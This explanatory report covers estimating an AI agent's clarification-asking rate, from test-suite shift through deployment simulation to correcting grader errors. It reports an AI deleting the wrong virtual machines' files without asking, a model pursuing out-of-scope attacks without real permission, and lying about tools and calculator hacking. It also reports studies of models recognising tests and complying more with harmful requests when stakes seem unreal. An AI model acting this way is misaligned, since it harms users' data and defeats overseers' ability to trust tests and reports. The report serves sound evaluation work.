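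A classifier can also succeed for trivial reasons. If every suite task ends with a full stop and many users leave it out, the classifier may be highly accurate without detecting anything relevant to whether the model asks. The company should read the tasks that the classifier was most confident about and check which features it used. It should also keep each user's tasks together when splitting the data. Otherwise, the classifier can learn a user's style in training and use it to classify that user's tasks in the held-out set.

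### When a difference is harmless

Rabanser and colleagues found that some large shifts were harmless. In one experiment, a model learned to recognise objects photographed from one side and was then tested on photographs taken from the other side. Their statistical tests easily detected the shift, but the model's accuracy did not fall. They also found a harmless shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had used for years. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, and the difference between the sets was very unlikely to be chance (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰).

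One study separated harmful shifts from harmless ones by getting correct labels for the examples that a classifier was most confident were new, then measuring the original model's accuracy on those alone. This required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the sample.

The company could do the same with the 100 production tasks that look least like the suite. If the agent asks about as often as it should on these tasks, their difference from the suite probably matters little. If it often guesses when it should ask, the trained behaviour probably doesn't transfer to them. The ask rate on these tasks is not an estimate of the overall rate in production, though, because the company chose them for being unusual.

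### Types of task that the suite lacks

No measure of distance shows how the agent behaves on a type of task missing from the suite. In the example above, the missing type is precise-looking tasks with several readings, which make up 20% of the ambiguous tasks. The covered types contribute 27 + 21 + 8 = 56 points to R. The missing type could add 0 to 20 points, so R could be between 56% and 76%. Testing more tasks of the covered types would not narrow this range.

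The company therefore needs a list of the task types missing from the suite as well as a distance. It can find candidates by looking for production tasks with no close match in the suite. *SHIFT-JEV* does this for individual inputs by measuring how far an input's embedding is from its nearest neighbours in a reference set. Someone then has to read the unmatched tasks and name what is new about them. These tasks might include instructions from another AI agent, dictated messages, or requests that change halfway through a job.

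A sample can also miss rare types of task. If none of 300 randomly chosen production tasks belongs to a certain type, that type could still make up as much as 1% of production tasks, at the usual 95% confidence level. A rare type may be worth including in the suite if a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

The way people build tests makes some gaps likely. *Work Agents* (2026), a review of agents for professional work, notes that experts who write tasks can control the difficulty but may leave out some conditions of real delegation. Tasks taken from real requests keep authentic material, but their coverage depends on the source of the requests and how researchers filtered them. Simulated environments include only situations that someone built and can check automatically. Filtering matters especially for deferral, because a test designer who wants one correct answer may discard ambiguous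 requests.

### How public benchmarks compare with real work

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in all, to 1,016 occupations in the United States. They used a language model to match tasks to a government database of occupations and work activities. They defined coverage as

coverage = categories that at least one task reaches / all categories.

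Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domains of work and 85.4% of the skills. More tasks did not guarantee wider coverage. GDPval covered 47.8% of domains with 220 tasks, while SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, covered 13.0% with 2,294.

Coverage ignores how often each category appears. For example, the company's suite covers all three of its types but is 30 points from the production mix. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared shares, and found that benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, which account for only 7.6% of US employment. About 88% of management work is digital, but management accounts for 1.4% of benchmark examples. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%.

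They suggest that researchers favour work that is easy to specify and check. Management and legal work often have ambiguous objectives, so public benchmarks are thinnest in some of the areas where an agent would have most reason to ask. But employment figures describe what people do, not what they hand over to agents, and coding may make up a far larger share of agents' work than of the workforce's. A company with its own traffic should compare its suite with that traffic.

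A narrow benchmark can also make agents look better than they are. τ²-Bench tests tool-using agents, and *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes new tasks for it that are harder and call for a wider range of tools. Across 11 pairings of agents and simulated users, scores were 5% to 80% lower than on the original tasks. Because the new tasks are both harder and more varied, the drop does not show how much variety alone matters.

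Real tasks also change over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21% and the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. The remaining types together must have fallen from about 43% to 40%. The total variation distance over the seven months was at least ½ × (14 + 7 + 10 + 3) = 17 points.

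If a suite had matched usage exactly in October, its mix of work would have differed from real usage by at least 17 percentage points by April. If the agent's ask rates on these types of work differed by up to 50 points, that shift could change the overall rate by as much as 8.5 points even if the agent stayed the same. The real distance may be larger, since the calculation groups the remaining types together. A model assigned each session to a type, and the study left out automated use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity.

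### Differences that the model can detect

If a small classifier can tell suite tasks from real ones, the agent may be able to as well. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. They showed each model transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real interactions, and asked questions such as whether the output was more likely to go to a user or to an evaluator. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

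The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall. The companies have since released stronger models, which may be even better at recognising tests.

These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. An agent in the middle of a job may never consider whether it is in a test, and Li and colleagues did not examine whether recognition changed behaviour. Their real transcripts also came from public sources and several models. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed, and those from Claude models seemed the most real. To avoid the same problem, the company should use transcripts from one version of its agent when it compares tests with production.

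A model's replies are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open models for a pattern of activity that distinguished test questions from real chats. At each model's best layer, this pattern gave an AUROC above 0.7, although at some layers it did worse than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test questions contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested. The internal pattern also predicted only weakly which replies would contain such signs.

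Some of this apparent awareness may be a response to format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models and found that 24 distinguished tests from real use better than chance. The best scored 0.714. The researchers then used some real requests written like benchmark questions and some tests written casually, so that format no longer showed which prompts were tests. The best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well fell to about chance.

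The evidence on whether models act differently when they detect a test is mixed. In the anti-scheming study, awareness of being tested reduced covert actions. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning models sometimes change their behaviour in such cases, and may comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences.

Nayan and colleagues found that the framing of a harmful request had large effects on compliance in some models and none in most. They gave 35 models the same requests with four different framings, and 21 of the 140 changes in compliance were statistically significant. Calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 percentage points. On average, models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real.

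The last two framings both reduced compliance, but they should have had opposite effects if models were just behaving better for an examiner. This suggests that the models were responding to a hint that the answer mattered. A model's ability to detect tests was also mostly unrelated to the study's other measures, so the company cannot infer from a high detection score that its agent's ask rate is wrong.

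None of these studies measured how often an agent asks for clarification. An agent that recognises a test might ask more often because it expects the test to reward caution, or less often because it expects nobody to answer. The company can check by writing two versions of each ambiguous task with the same ambiguity and the same stakes, one that looks like a typical test and one with realistic file names, earlier messages and the loose wording of real users. If the agent asks equally often on both, these cues have little effect. Running some identical tasks twice would show how much the rate varies by chance. When Nayan and colleagues repeated harmless prompts in this way, the rates differed by 0.14 points on average.

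Even a suite of real tasks can give the wrong ask rate if the company runs it on a different system from the one users will have, since ask rates in AM-BENCH depended heavily on the harness. The company should run the suite with the same system prompt, tools, memory and settings as its users. This would also remove some of the cues that distinguish a test from real work.

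## Predicting the rate in production before release

The company's agent asks on 79% of the ambiguous tasks in the suite, but its users will send a different mix of tasks. If the company has some idea of what they will send, it can forecast the production rate before release by correcting the suite's result for the difference in mix, or by running the new agent on real conversations from an earlier product.

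### Reweighting the suite

Reweighting makes some suite tasks count for more and others for less, so that the suite as a whole matches production. The weight of each task depends on its type:

w(type) = share of production / share of the suite.

Suppose the suite has 500 ambiguous tasks, and a pilot suggests that production will have the 30/50/20 mix of the running example.

| Type | Suite tasks | Agent asked | Weight | Weighted tasks | Weighted asks |
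|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 300 | 270 | 0.5 | 150 | 135 |
| Several readings | 150 | 105 | 1.67 | 250 | 175 |
| Contradictory instructions | 50 | 20 | 2 | 100 | 40 |
| **Total** | **500** | **395** | | **500** | **350** |

The plain ask rate is 395/500, or 79%, and the reweighted rate is 350/500, or 70%. The company has this forecast before any customer uses the agent.

The forecast is less precise than an ordinary average of 500 tasks, because 50 of the tasks now supply a fifth of the total weight. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted tasks that would give roughly the same precision:

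n(effective) = (Σw)² / Σw², summed over the tasks.

Here the effective sample size is 500² / (300 × 0.5² + 150 × 1.67² + 50 × 2²), or about 361. A rate of 70% from 361 tasks has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 65% to 75%. The production shares are also estimates. If they come from a pilot with 100 ambiguous tasks, the standard error rises to about 3 points.

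The company could improve the forecast without adding tasks by writing more of the types that matter most in production. With 108 tasks that lack information, 275 with several readings and 117 with contradictory instructions, the standard error would fall from 2.4 to 1.9 points. The forecast would be worse if the suite neglected a common type. If 45 of the tasks with contradictory instructions were replaced by tasks that lack information, leaving only five among the 500, each of the five would have a weight of 20. The effective sample size would be about 101, and a fifth of the forecast would depend on those five tasks.

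A classifier that distinguishes suite tasks from production tasks can also supply weights. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a task a probability s of coming from production, the task's weight is s / (1 − s). A classifier given only the task's type would assign a contradictory instruction a probability of 2/3 and therefore a weight of 2, as in the table. A classifier given the full text can correct for unlabelled differences, but it may separate the two sets too well. Suppose it gives 5% of the suite's 500 tasks a 95% probability of coming from production, and the rest a 5% probability. The weights are then 19 and about 0.05, and the weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 28 equally weighted tasks.

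### When reweighting fails

Reweighting changes how much each type counts and leaves the ask rate within each type alone. The forecast is therefore right only if the agent responds to production tasks of a given type as it does to the suite's. Its error is

Σ share of production × (ask rate in the suite − ask rate in production), summed over the types.

In the earlier example, precise-looking requests lowered the agent's ask rate on tasks with several readings from 70% to 46%, and its overall rate to 58%. The forecast of 70% would be 12 points too high. The interval of 65% to 75% would not include the true rate, because the standard error covers only chance variation in the sample.

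Long sessions, a different system prompt or an agent that recognises the suite as a test could break the assumption in the same way. The company can guard against some of these by dividing the types further. But three types, two settings (chat and agent) and two session lengths make twelve groups, and a suite with 50 contradictory instructions would have only 12 or 13 in each of that type's four groups. A type missing from the suite has no weight, because its share of the suite is zero.

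### Running the new model on old conversations

A developer with an earlier product can avoid much of this by testing the new model on what users actually wrote. OpenAI published a method for doing so in June 2026 and calls it deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set it out in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, which makes up the *prefix*, and delete everything after it.
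2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

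The sample takes its mix of tasks, wording and conversation lengths from real use, so the developer doesn't need to divide tasks into types or assume that the model responds the same way to every task of a type. The developer still has to assume that users will write to the new model much as they did to the earlier one.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four versions of the GPT-5 series. They removed identifying details and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, API and Codex use, and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results.

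The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were registered publicly and fixed before the results were examined, although the procedure had been improved after the model's release. The forecasts for the earlier versions were made in retrospect.

### How good the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Nine categories of disallowed content had scores on both. Over three releases, their rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six errors from the challenging prompts were for extremism, where the prompts had drawn no unsafe replies from any model and so could not show a change. On the 14 smaller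 changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times, little better than chance.

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. But a high correlation is easy to get when some categories are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2.

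That simple assumption was hard to beat. The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's actual rates did. To test it, the researchers scored each forecast p by

−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of replies in the category and N is the number sampled. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave no support to the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

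Some of the individual forecasts show why. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted falls in invented facts and in calculator hacking, where the model uses the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Both rose, and these two errors worsened the simulation's average score more than the correct prediction improved it. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far a developer can rely on the method.

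The result also depended on correcting a copying error. The registered figure for invented facts under GPT-5.2 was 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better by comparison. Before the correction, the p-value was 0.20. The researchers also fixed a mistake that had weakened the challenging prompts. The simulation still beat those prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation because they made the fix after seeing the outcomes.

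Overall, the simulation predicted rates about as well as last release's rates did, which they attribute to many rates having barely moved. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 where it changed less. This is reassuring about the cases that matter most, but a developer can only tell which categories those are after the release. Before then, a forecast of a large change could be correct or could be an error in the simulation.

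The search for unlisted misbehaviour has succeeded once. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have caught it before release. The audit of real conversations for GPT-5.4 found nothing new. The researchers sampled 700,000 conversations, in which a behaviour that occurred in 0.003% of replies would appear about 20 times. They assumed the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, but one retrospective discovery of a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence for that assumption.

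### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated conditions differ from production, or because users write differently to the new model. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment as well as on those from GPT-5.2's. If F is the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, S is the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and A is the actual rate, then

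F / A = (F / S) × (S / A).

F/S measures the effect of the older conversations, because the model and the simulated conditions are the same for F and S. S/A measures the effect of the simulated conditions, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same for S and A. These effects can offset each other. If the older conversations raise a rate by half and the simulated conditions halve it, the forecast is only 25% too low.

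The largest errors came mainly from the simulated conditions. If the simulation had been perfect, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking must include at least an eightfold error from the simulation. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with a different version of the software from the one in production, and say they have since fixed this.

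In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI tries to cancel such errors by comparing two simulations. It ran both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new series, on GPT-5.5's conversations and reported the relative change, which removes any distortion that affects both models equally. OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and found a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for other misbehaviour. But it had changed the procedure so much since forecasting GPT-5.5's rates that it could not fairly check those forecasts against the observed rates. A developer that wants a record of its accuracy has to keep running the old procedure until it can make that comparison.

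The effect of older conversations was smaller but may grow with the time between them and the release. Williams and colleagues compared how much each rate varied from week to week within a deployment with how much it changed from one deployment to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger, so for a typical category the rate depended more on which weeks the researchers looked at than on which of two consecutive models users had. The change between releases mattered more only for the quarter of categories that varied most.

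A change in users may not be why the rates moved. OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the traffic. The researchers conclude that a developer should sample the most recent conversations, which they had not done themselves. The company's agent could have the same problem, since a forecast of 70% from spring conversations may be inaccurate for an autumn release.

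### Whether the model notices

Real conversations should also give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. To check, Williams and colleagues showed complete transcripts from GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from a test or real use. The copies classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of conventional tests. Their reasoning suggested that they mostly relied on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

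GPT-5.2 also reasoned about being graded or monitored while writing its replies in only 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 0.8% to 76% in the conventional tests. So for a single reply in an ordinary chat, the simulation seems to have solved most of the problem of test awareness.

Later results for coding agents are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports running the new model on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so OpenAI treats the comparison with caution. Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol across all tasks, and a similar 57% fewer after OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had voiced such awareness.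 Excluding those tasks accounts only for awareness that a model writes down, and the study of six open models described earlier found that most replies to test questions contained no sign of awareness.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chat because their work depends on files, databases and services that have changed since the original conversation. A developer can't run an unreleased model on live systems either, because it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate each tool's responses. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff.

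The simulating model had four aids: the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. A judging model then saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

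The researchers had tuned the prompts for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and later models did not quite match this result. The judge chose the simulated run 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. Simulation is also harder when the new model departs from the old one's path, because the original session then helps less. If the new model opens a different file, the simulator has to work out the result from the other aids or make it up.

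OpenAI has checked one agentic forecast against real use. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored how its staff used the model. One incident from that monitoring is close to this report's case of deferring on ambiguity. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find those names in one location, it picked three others without asking and deleted their working files. It later acknowledged that the user might have lost unsaved work.

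### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders cannot see a developer's traffic, but they can run a model on public conversations such as WildChat, a collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their chats be published. Williams and colleagues ran three models on 100,000 of these conversations. The average error in the predicted rates was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

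The averages obscure larger errors in categories that matter for agents. In a companion study with more models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked separately at six categories they considered closest to agentic work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. The errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

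Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and the error grew most for concealed uncertainty. This would matter less for deferral, because a grader can see from the reply and the tool calls whether the model asked a question. A researcher could therefore use WildChat to estimate how often a chat model asks about a vague first message, but WildChat would be a poor guide to how often an agent asks while working through a customer database.

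### Applying the method to deferral

OpenAI says that deployment simulation could forecast any property of a model's behaviour in use, but for deferral its published results cover only asking when there is no need. One of the 20 categories is "confirmation hacking", which the paper's appendix defines as seeking needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. The forecast for this category was one of the better ones. The rate was 45.0 per 100,000 replies under GPT-5.2, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 22.6, and the actual rate was 17.6. No category covers failing to ask when an instruction is ambiguous.

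Even the figure for needless questions counts them as a share of all replies, whereas the company would define its over-asking rate as a share of replies to clear tasks. All the evidence also comes from OpenAI, which ran its own models on its own traffic and used its own models as graders. Registering the GPT-5.4 forecasts made it harder to pick flattering results, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the study on the same conversations.

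To forecast its ask rate, the company would need stored conversations from an earlier assistant, with the files, tools and memory as they were at the time. It could then proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent weeks, and keep everything up to each one.
2. Label each task as ambiguous or clear before generating any new replies. The labels then stay the same for every version of the agent that the company tests.
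3. Run the new agent on each prefix with the system prompt, settings and tools that it will have in production.
4. Label each reply as asking or not, and calculate the ask rate on the ambiguous tasks and the over-asking rate on the clear ones.
5. Repeat the labelling on real traffic after release, with the same instructions to the graders.

This would take far fewer conversations than OpenAI used, because asking is much more common than most of OpenAI's categories, which are rare. If a tenth of 4,000 sampled messages are ambiguous, the sample contains 400 ambiguous tasks, and an ask rate of 70% would have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

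The company could also correct for faults in the simulation, as OpenAI does. Suppose the old assistant asked on 60% of ambiguous tasks in real use but on 54% when the company simulated it on the same conversations. If the new agent asks on 63% in the simulation, the forecast is 63 × 60/54 = 70%. For common behaviours, this multiplication can give a forecast above 100%, since a simulated rate of 95% would become 106%. Applying the correction to the odds (the chance of asking divided by the chance of not asking) avoids this, and gives about 69% in the first case.

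The company can also compare this forecast with the reweighted one. If reweighting the suite gives 70% and the replay gives 58%, real tasks of a given type probably differ from the suite's in some way that affects how often the agent asks, as the precise-looking requests did. The company could then read the replies to find out what the suite lacks before release.

Some high-stakes ambiguities may be too rare to appear in a random sample. OpenAI says its own experiments can't detect behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The company's sample is smaller than OpenAI's, so it would miss much more. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and correcting for the bias. For example, the company could include ten times as many requests to delete data as a random sample would contain, and give each a tenth of the usual weight when calculating the overall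 rate.

Old conversations can bias a forecast of the deferral rate because they contain the old assistant's replies. If that assistant guessed whenever a request was ambiguous, the new agent may continue the pattern when given a long prefix. In production, the conversation would contain the new agent's own earlier questions instead, so the forecast could be too low for late messages. The company can check this by comparing late messages with first messages.

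### Questions that arise midway through a task

Deployment simulation stops after one turn by the model, which in a chat means one reply. In the earlier price-list example, the agent has to open the folder to find out that it holds two lists. If the simulation ends with a first reply such as "I'll find the list and prepare the email", it never reaches the point at which the agent should ask.

The forecast depends on how the company labels tasks whose gaps appear only later in the run. Suppose that half of the ambiguous tasks have a gap visible in the instruction, and the agent asks on 80% of these in full runs. The other half have a gap that appears later, and the agent asks on 60% of those. The true ask rate is then 70%. A labeller who sees only the instruction will mark the tasks with later gaps as clear, so the forecast will be 80%. If the labeller also sees the folder, those tasks will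 count as ambiguous, but the agent will not yet have asked about any of them, so the forecast will be 40%.

With simulated tools, one turn can include many steps, so the agent may reach the folder. The simulator must then reproduce the ambiguity. If it generates a folder with only one price list, the agent has nothing to ask about. Copying the real folder solves this for files, but not for ambiguity that depends on a live service or a colleague's reply.

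The company could also cut off stored sessions just after the step that revealed a gap and have the new agent take the next step. This directly tests whether the new agent stops to ask. It doesn't show how often the new agent would find the gap by itself, because the old assistant had already found it.

A turn that ends with a question also doesn't show whether the agent will wait for an answer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated security exercises in which it could attack systems outside the scope of its task. According to OpenAI's summary, the model often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A replay that stopped at the request for permission would have counted those cases as deferring.

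Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. But they were forecasting misbehaviour that a grader can usually see in one reply, such as hateful content or an invented fact. For deferral, the company would do better to run at least a few hundred jobs to the end, with simulated tools and a simulated user who answers questions, and compare the resulting ask rate with the single-turn rate.

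## Measuring the behaviour in live traffic

Once the agent is in production, the company can measure its ask rate and compare it with the forecast. It draws a random sample of real tasks, finds the ambiguous ones, labels the agent's replies, and checks some of those labels against human labels. Finding the ambiguous tasks is the hardest step. Someone labelled every task in the test suite, but users don't mark their ambiguous requests, and often don't realise the requests are ambiguous.

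### Drawing the sample

The company should sample whole tasks at random from all of its traffic. Long jobs would dominate a sample of individual steps, since a job with 200 tool calls is 100 times as likely to supply a step as a job with two. Part of the data in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has this problem. Anthropic couldn't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it sampled single tool calls, and it notes that this over-represents deployments with many calls in a row. A company that runs its own agent can link the steps, as Anthropic could for Claude Code.

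A few customers may also supply much of the sample, and their tasks will resemble one another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of single comparisons when calculating margins of error. The company could resample whole customers in the same way.

### Finding the ambiguous tasks

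If a tenth of tasks are ambiguous, people would have to read 1,000 to find about 100. Using a language model, the detector, to flag the tasks that look ambiguous takes less human effort. Suppose the detector flags 80% of ambiguous tasks and 5% of clear ones, and that the agent asks on 70% of ambiguous tasks and 5% of clear ones. The table shows what the company would record from 1,000 tasks.

| | If 10% are ambiguous | If 20% are ambiguous |
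|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous tasks flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Clear tasks flagged by mistake | 45 | 40 |
| Flagged tasks on which the agent asked | 56 + 2.25 | 112 + 2 |
| **Recorded ask rate** | **47%** | **57%** |

The recorded rate rises by ten points although the agent behaves identically in both columns. The rate is too low in both because the flagged set includes clear tasks, on which the agent rarely asks. When ambiguous tasks are more common, they make up more of the flagged set (80% instead of 64%), so the recorded rate is closer to the true rate. If the share of ambiguous tasks fell from 20% to 10%, the company would see a ten-point drop that looked like drift.

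To remove this error, people can read the flagged tasks, or a random sample of them, and discard the clear ones. The ask rate on the remaining tasks is 70% either way (56/80 or 112/160).

This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent of whether the agent asks. The assumption fails if the detector can see the reply, because a question from the agent strongly suggests that the task was ambiguous. Suppose the agent asks on 70 of 100 ambiguous tasks, and the detector finds 90% of those 70 but only 57% of the other 30. It still finds 80 of the 100, but the agent asked on 63 of those 80. The company would record a rate of 79%, the same as in the test suite, when the true rate is 70%.

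Hiding the reply does not fully solve the problem, because the detector and the agent may overlook the same ambiguities. In the earlier example, precise-looking requests made up a fifth of the ambiguous tasks and the agent asked on only 10% of them, so its true ask rate was 58%. A detector that found every other ambiguous task but none of these would also have a sensitivity of 80%. The company would then record an ask rate of 70%, which matches its forecast, and miss the agent's failure to ask on precise-looking requests.

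People therefore need to read some unflagged tasks too. Out of 10,000 tasks, the detector would flag about 1,250. If people read 400 of these and 600 of the rest, they would find about 256 ambiguous tasks in the first group and 14 in the second. Each task should count for the number of tasks it represents, which is 3.1 for a flagged task and 14.6 for an unflagged one. This would bring the estimate back to 58%, with a standard error of about 3.8 points, compared with 4.9 if people had read 1,000 tasks chosen at random. But the 14 ambiguous tasks from the unflagged group would carry a fifth of the total weight, so mislabelling even a few of them would noticeably affect the estimate.

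### Correcting the grader's mistakes

The company also needs a grader for the replies, and a language model is the affordable choice when there are thousands of them. Its sensitivity is the share of real questions that it labels as asking. Its specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly labels as not asking. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a true ask rate of 70% reads as

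0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 5% = 64.5%.

If the company switched to a grader with a sensitivity of 80%, the reading would drop to 57.5%. That drop would be a measurement artefact more than half as large as the twelve-point fall in the running example.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this kind of error in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models:

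true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first grader, this gives (0.645 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 70%. For the second, it gives (0.575 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, which is also 70%. The same formula can correct the detector's estimate of how common ambiguity is. If the detector flags 12.5% of tasks, the corrected share is (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 10%.

The over-asking rate needs this correction even more. If the agent asks on 5% of clear tasks, the first grader will record 9.25%, and more than half of the needless questions it flags will be false positives. The effect is stronger for rarer events. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when one item in 1,000 breaks the rules, a false-positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of the detections false.

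As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the formula also gives a negative corrected rate whenever the reading is below the false-positive rate. If the first grader recorded 4% over-asking, the corrected figure would be −1.2%. The company should then report that the rate is too low for this grader to measure, and have people read more of the clear tasks.

A grader that misses most of what it looks for is worse still. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked production agents handling transactions. It recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and in one case it reported no defects. The correction can't recover the true rate from that result, because a grader this weak might well report zero whether defects were rare or fairly common.

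### How many labels people must provide

The company has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity by having people label a random sample of the graded replies without seeing the grader's answers. If two careful people often disagree about whether a reply counts as asking, the company needs to clarify its definition before it blames the grader.

Since people are labelling replies anyway, the company could ignore the grader and estimate the rate from their labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the grader's corrected rate is more precise than that estimate. If the grader has labelled a very large number of replies, the first grader's corrected rate is about as precise as an estimate from twice as many human labels. With the second grader, the drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% is enough to make the corrected rate slightly less precise than the human labels alone.

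Lee and colleagues tested seven models as graders on Chatbot Arena, where the task is to predict which of two replies a person preferred. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Recognising a question should be easier than predicting a preference, but the company still has to check that its grader is accurate enough.

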